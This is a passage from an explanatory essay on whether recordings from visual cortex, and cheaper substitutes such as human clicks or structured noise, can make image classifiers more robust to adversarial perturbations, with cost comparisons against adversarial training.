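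Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, approach the question mathematically. (Xaq Pitkow also worked on the 2019 mouse study.) In their model, the correct output is a linear function of the input plus noise, and the recorded neurons respond to only some directions in the input. The learner first estimates those directions from $n_B$ brain samples. It then learns the task from $n_T$ labelled samples, with a penalty on using any other direction. If $\varepsilon(n_B,n_T)$ is the resulting test error, the exchange rate $\rho$ satisfies

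$$\varepsilon(n_B,n_T)=\varepsilon(0,\,n_T+\rho\,n_B).$$

An exchange rate of 3 means that each brain sample is worth three extra labelled samples. The rate falls as brain samples accumulate, and with unlimited data of both kinds their total value approaches

$$v=\frac{\sigma_y^2\,(d_x-d_\ell)^2}{d_x\,m^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_y^2$ is the noise in the labels, $d_x$ the number of input dimensions and $d_\ell$ the number of dimensions to which the recorded neurons respond. The misalignment $m$ measures how much of the task depends on features missing from the recordings. With $\sigma_y^2=1$, $d_x=100$, $d_\ell=10$ and $m=0.1$, unlimited brain data are worth 8,100 labelled samples. Doubling $m$ cuts this to 2,025. An extra 8,100 samples would be a large addition to a dataset of 10,000 but would add less than 1% to a dataset of a million.

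The theory may also explain robustness. In the limit of large samples, brain data reduce error only along directions that the recorded neurons do not respond to, because the learner can infer from the data what it can safely disregard. If the test inputs vary more in those directions, the data are usually worth more. This would fit the large gains on pixel noise, since V1 may not respond to much of it. Lewis and colleagues find that adversarial inputs can make the exchange rate negative. This could happen if the penalty suppresses a feature that the task needs but the recordings missed, and the test inputs depend heavily on that feature.

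Real networks and neurons are far from linear, and the model's unlimited supply of independent samples has little to do with a pixel-by-pixel attack. But the model's prediction that even completely unrelated brain data can help slightly agrees with several of the shuffled controls. Lewis and colleagues conclude that brain data are most valuable in small or moderate amounts, when labelled examples are scarce and the task is much harder to learn than the neural responses.

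### Cost compared with adversarial training

In the mouse study, the neural term roughly doubled the training time, to about 4.5 hours, and raised the median L-infinity distance by 0.23 grey levels. Seven-step adversarial training takes about eight times as long as ordinary training and raised the distance by about 6.8 grey levels. That is nearly one grey level for each added multiple of ordinary training time, or about four times the gain from the mouse target, even ignoring the cost of the mouse recordings. The ratio is only approximate because the distances come from different networks.

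Supporters can reply that adversarial training takes far more computation as it approaches human performance. Mineault and colleagues write that the most robust CIFAR networks needed about as much computation as GPT-3.5, a large language model, and still fall short of people. They estimate that each additional percentage point of robust accuracy takes about twice the computation, so even a one-point gain from neural data might be worth having. In their simulations, though, the one-point gain came from a noise-free teacher. Another alternative is to train on a larger number of ordinary images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that certified robust accuracy, the share of images on which a network provably resists every change within the budget, rises about linearly with the logarithm of the amount of training data. Returns diminish here too, but photographs cost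 much less than recordings.

Lewis and colleagues also compare the cost of brain samples and labels. In an fMRI example that they deliberately made favourable to brain data, collecting brain data is no longer worthwhile once a sample costs 20 times as much as a label. They assume one sample every two seconds for both, so an hour of scanning would have to cost less than 20 times an hour of labelling. They consider it good news that a small recording may already capture most of the available value.

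The size of the gains is a separate objection, though the results for IT are better than the small distances from the mouse study suggest. Summarising earlier work, Mineault and colleagues report that the CORnet-S study raised accuracy by 20.9 percentage points on images like those in training, under perturbations of up to about a quarter of a grey level. On COCO photographs the gain was 11.1 points at up to about half a grey level. These gains are substantial, but the perturbations were very small and the comparison networks had no defence. Mineault and colleagues consider comparisons with robust networks more relevant to AI safety, and most of the studies lack them.

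### From small classifiers to current models

The published tests used ResNets, VGG-19, AlexNet and the CORnet family, often on images 32 or 64 pixels wide. Many current systems instead use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly update each patch's description using information from the others. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* that these networks have received little attention in robustness research, although they are part of many models that answer questions about images or control robots.

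In one study, vision transformers trained further on images with common corruptions did better on new images with the same corruptions but not on other types. Neural regularization is meant to fill this kind of gap, since it doesn't require knowing the corruption in advance. No one appears to have published an experiment that trained a vision transformer or a multimodal model on cortical recordings and then tested its robustness to altered images. The survey of twelve vision-language models measured their existing similarity to the brain without changing their training.

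The similarity loss would allow such an experiment, because it compares tables of similarities and so works for any network that produces a list of numbers for each image. Choosing the layer would be harder, because the rough match between convolutional layers and cortical areas may not carry over. A more basic problem may be that large models have already learned from enormous numbers of images. Lewis and colleagues' theory predicts that brain data would save the least in such cases.

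The evidence in the roadmap is mixed for other kinds of model. One group fine-tuned three families of speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, and the models improved on tasks that require understanding meaning. Another group fine-tuned large language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions and found no effect, possibly because it had too little data. Neither result concerns attacks on images.

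Even a very robust image classifier would solve only a small part of the safety problem. Mineault and colleagues divide technical safety into robustness, specification (getting a system to do what people mean) and assurance (checking that it works as intended), and their main concern is future autonomous agents. They argue that such agents need reliable perception to act safely in unfamiliar places, and that adversarial weaknesses also occur in language models and Go programs. The argument about perception is reasonable for robots and vehicles. The other examples show that the problem is general, but recordings from visual cortex provide no training targets for text or board games.

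### Cheaper signals and the hope of doing without recordings

Another reviewer of the paper by Li and colleagues asked how anyone would use the method in practice, given the effort of recording responses, building a predictive model and training on both tasks. The reviewer later welcomed the technical clarifications and new experiments in the reply, but did not return to this question. In the published paper, Li and colleagues propose a long-term solution, which is to find out why neural regularization works and then train networks on that principle alone.

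People's behaviour is a cheaper source of information about human vision. In one project described in the roadmap, people clicked on the parts of an image that mattered for recognising it, and researchers trained networks to attend to the same places, without using neural recordings. The networks relied less on fine detail, matched IT neurons better and resisted L2 attacks better. Mineault and colleagues argue that neural data must therefore either reveal something that behaviour can't, or supply more information for the same money. They cite other researchers' estimate that many kinds of behaviour convey at most about 10 bits per second. Implanted electrodes have reached similar rates in devices that decode speech or movement, but clicks are far easier to collect in large numbers.

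A network can also become more like the brain without data from people or animals. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) replaced the usual 1,000 training categories with a small number of broad groups, derived from another network's representation of the images. Networks trained on these groups matched later visual areas in macaques and humans at least as well as ordinary networks did. Networks trained on groups derived from pixels matched those areas worse than untrained networks did, so the pixel target probably improves robustness for some reason other than resemblance to later visual areas.

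Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tried to use a principle from cortex directly in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*. Earlier work on mouse V1 had suggested that neural responses vary most in directions that don't matter for the task. To imitate this, they measured how attacks or image distortions changed the activity in one layer of a trained network. They added random noise with the same correlations as these changes to that layer, then retrained the later layers on clean images. The later layers learned to tolerate changes in the directions that the attack tends to exploit.

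On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, they attacked the network with the self-adjusting version of PGD at a budget of 0.1, or about 26 grey levels. Accuracy was 54% with the structured noise and 26% with the same amount of unstructured noise. Noise patterns taken from one attack also worked against others, and patterns taken from images with random pixel noise worked nearly as well or better, so the method doesn't require adversarial examples. But the noise helped little against ordinary distortions such as motion blur unless its pattern came from the same distortion. The group reports similar results for a vision transformer on CIFAR10.

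The structured noise had a much smaller advantage under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Some of its benefit against PGD may therefore come from making the gradients unreliable, as happened with the noise defence that failed when the attack averaged over 25 draws. Applying the same averaging here, then attacking with the noise switched off, would show how much of the protection the later layers had learned.
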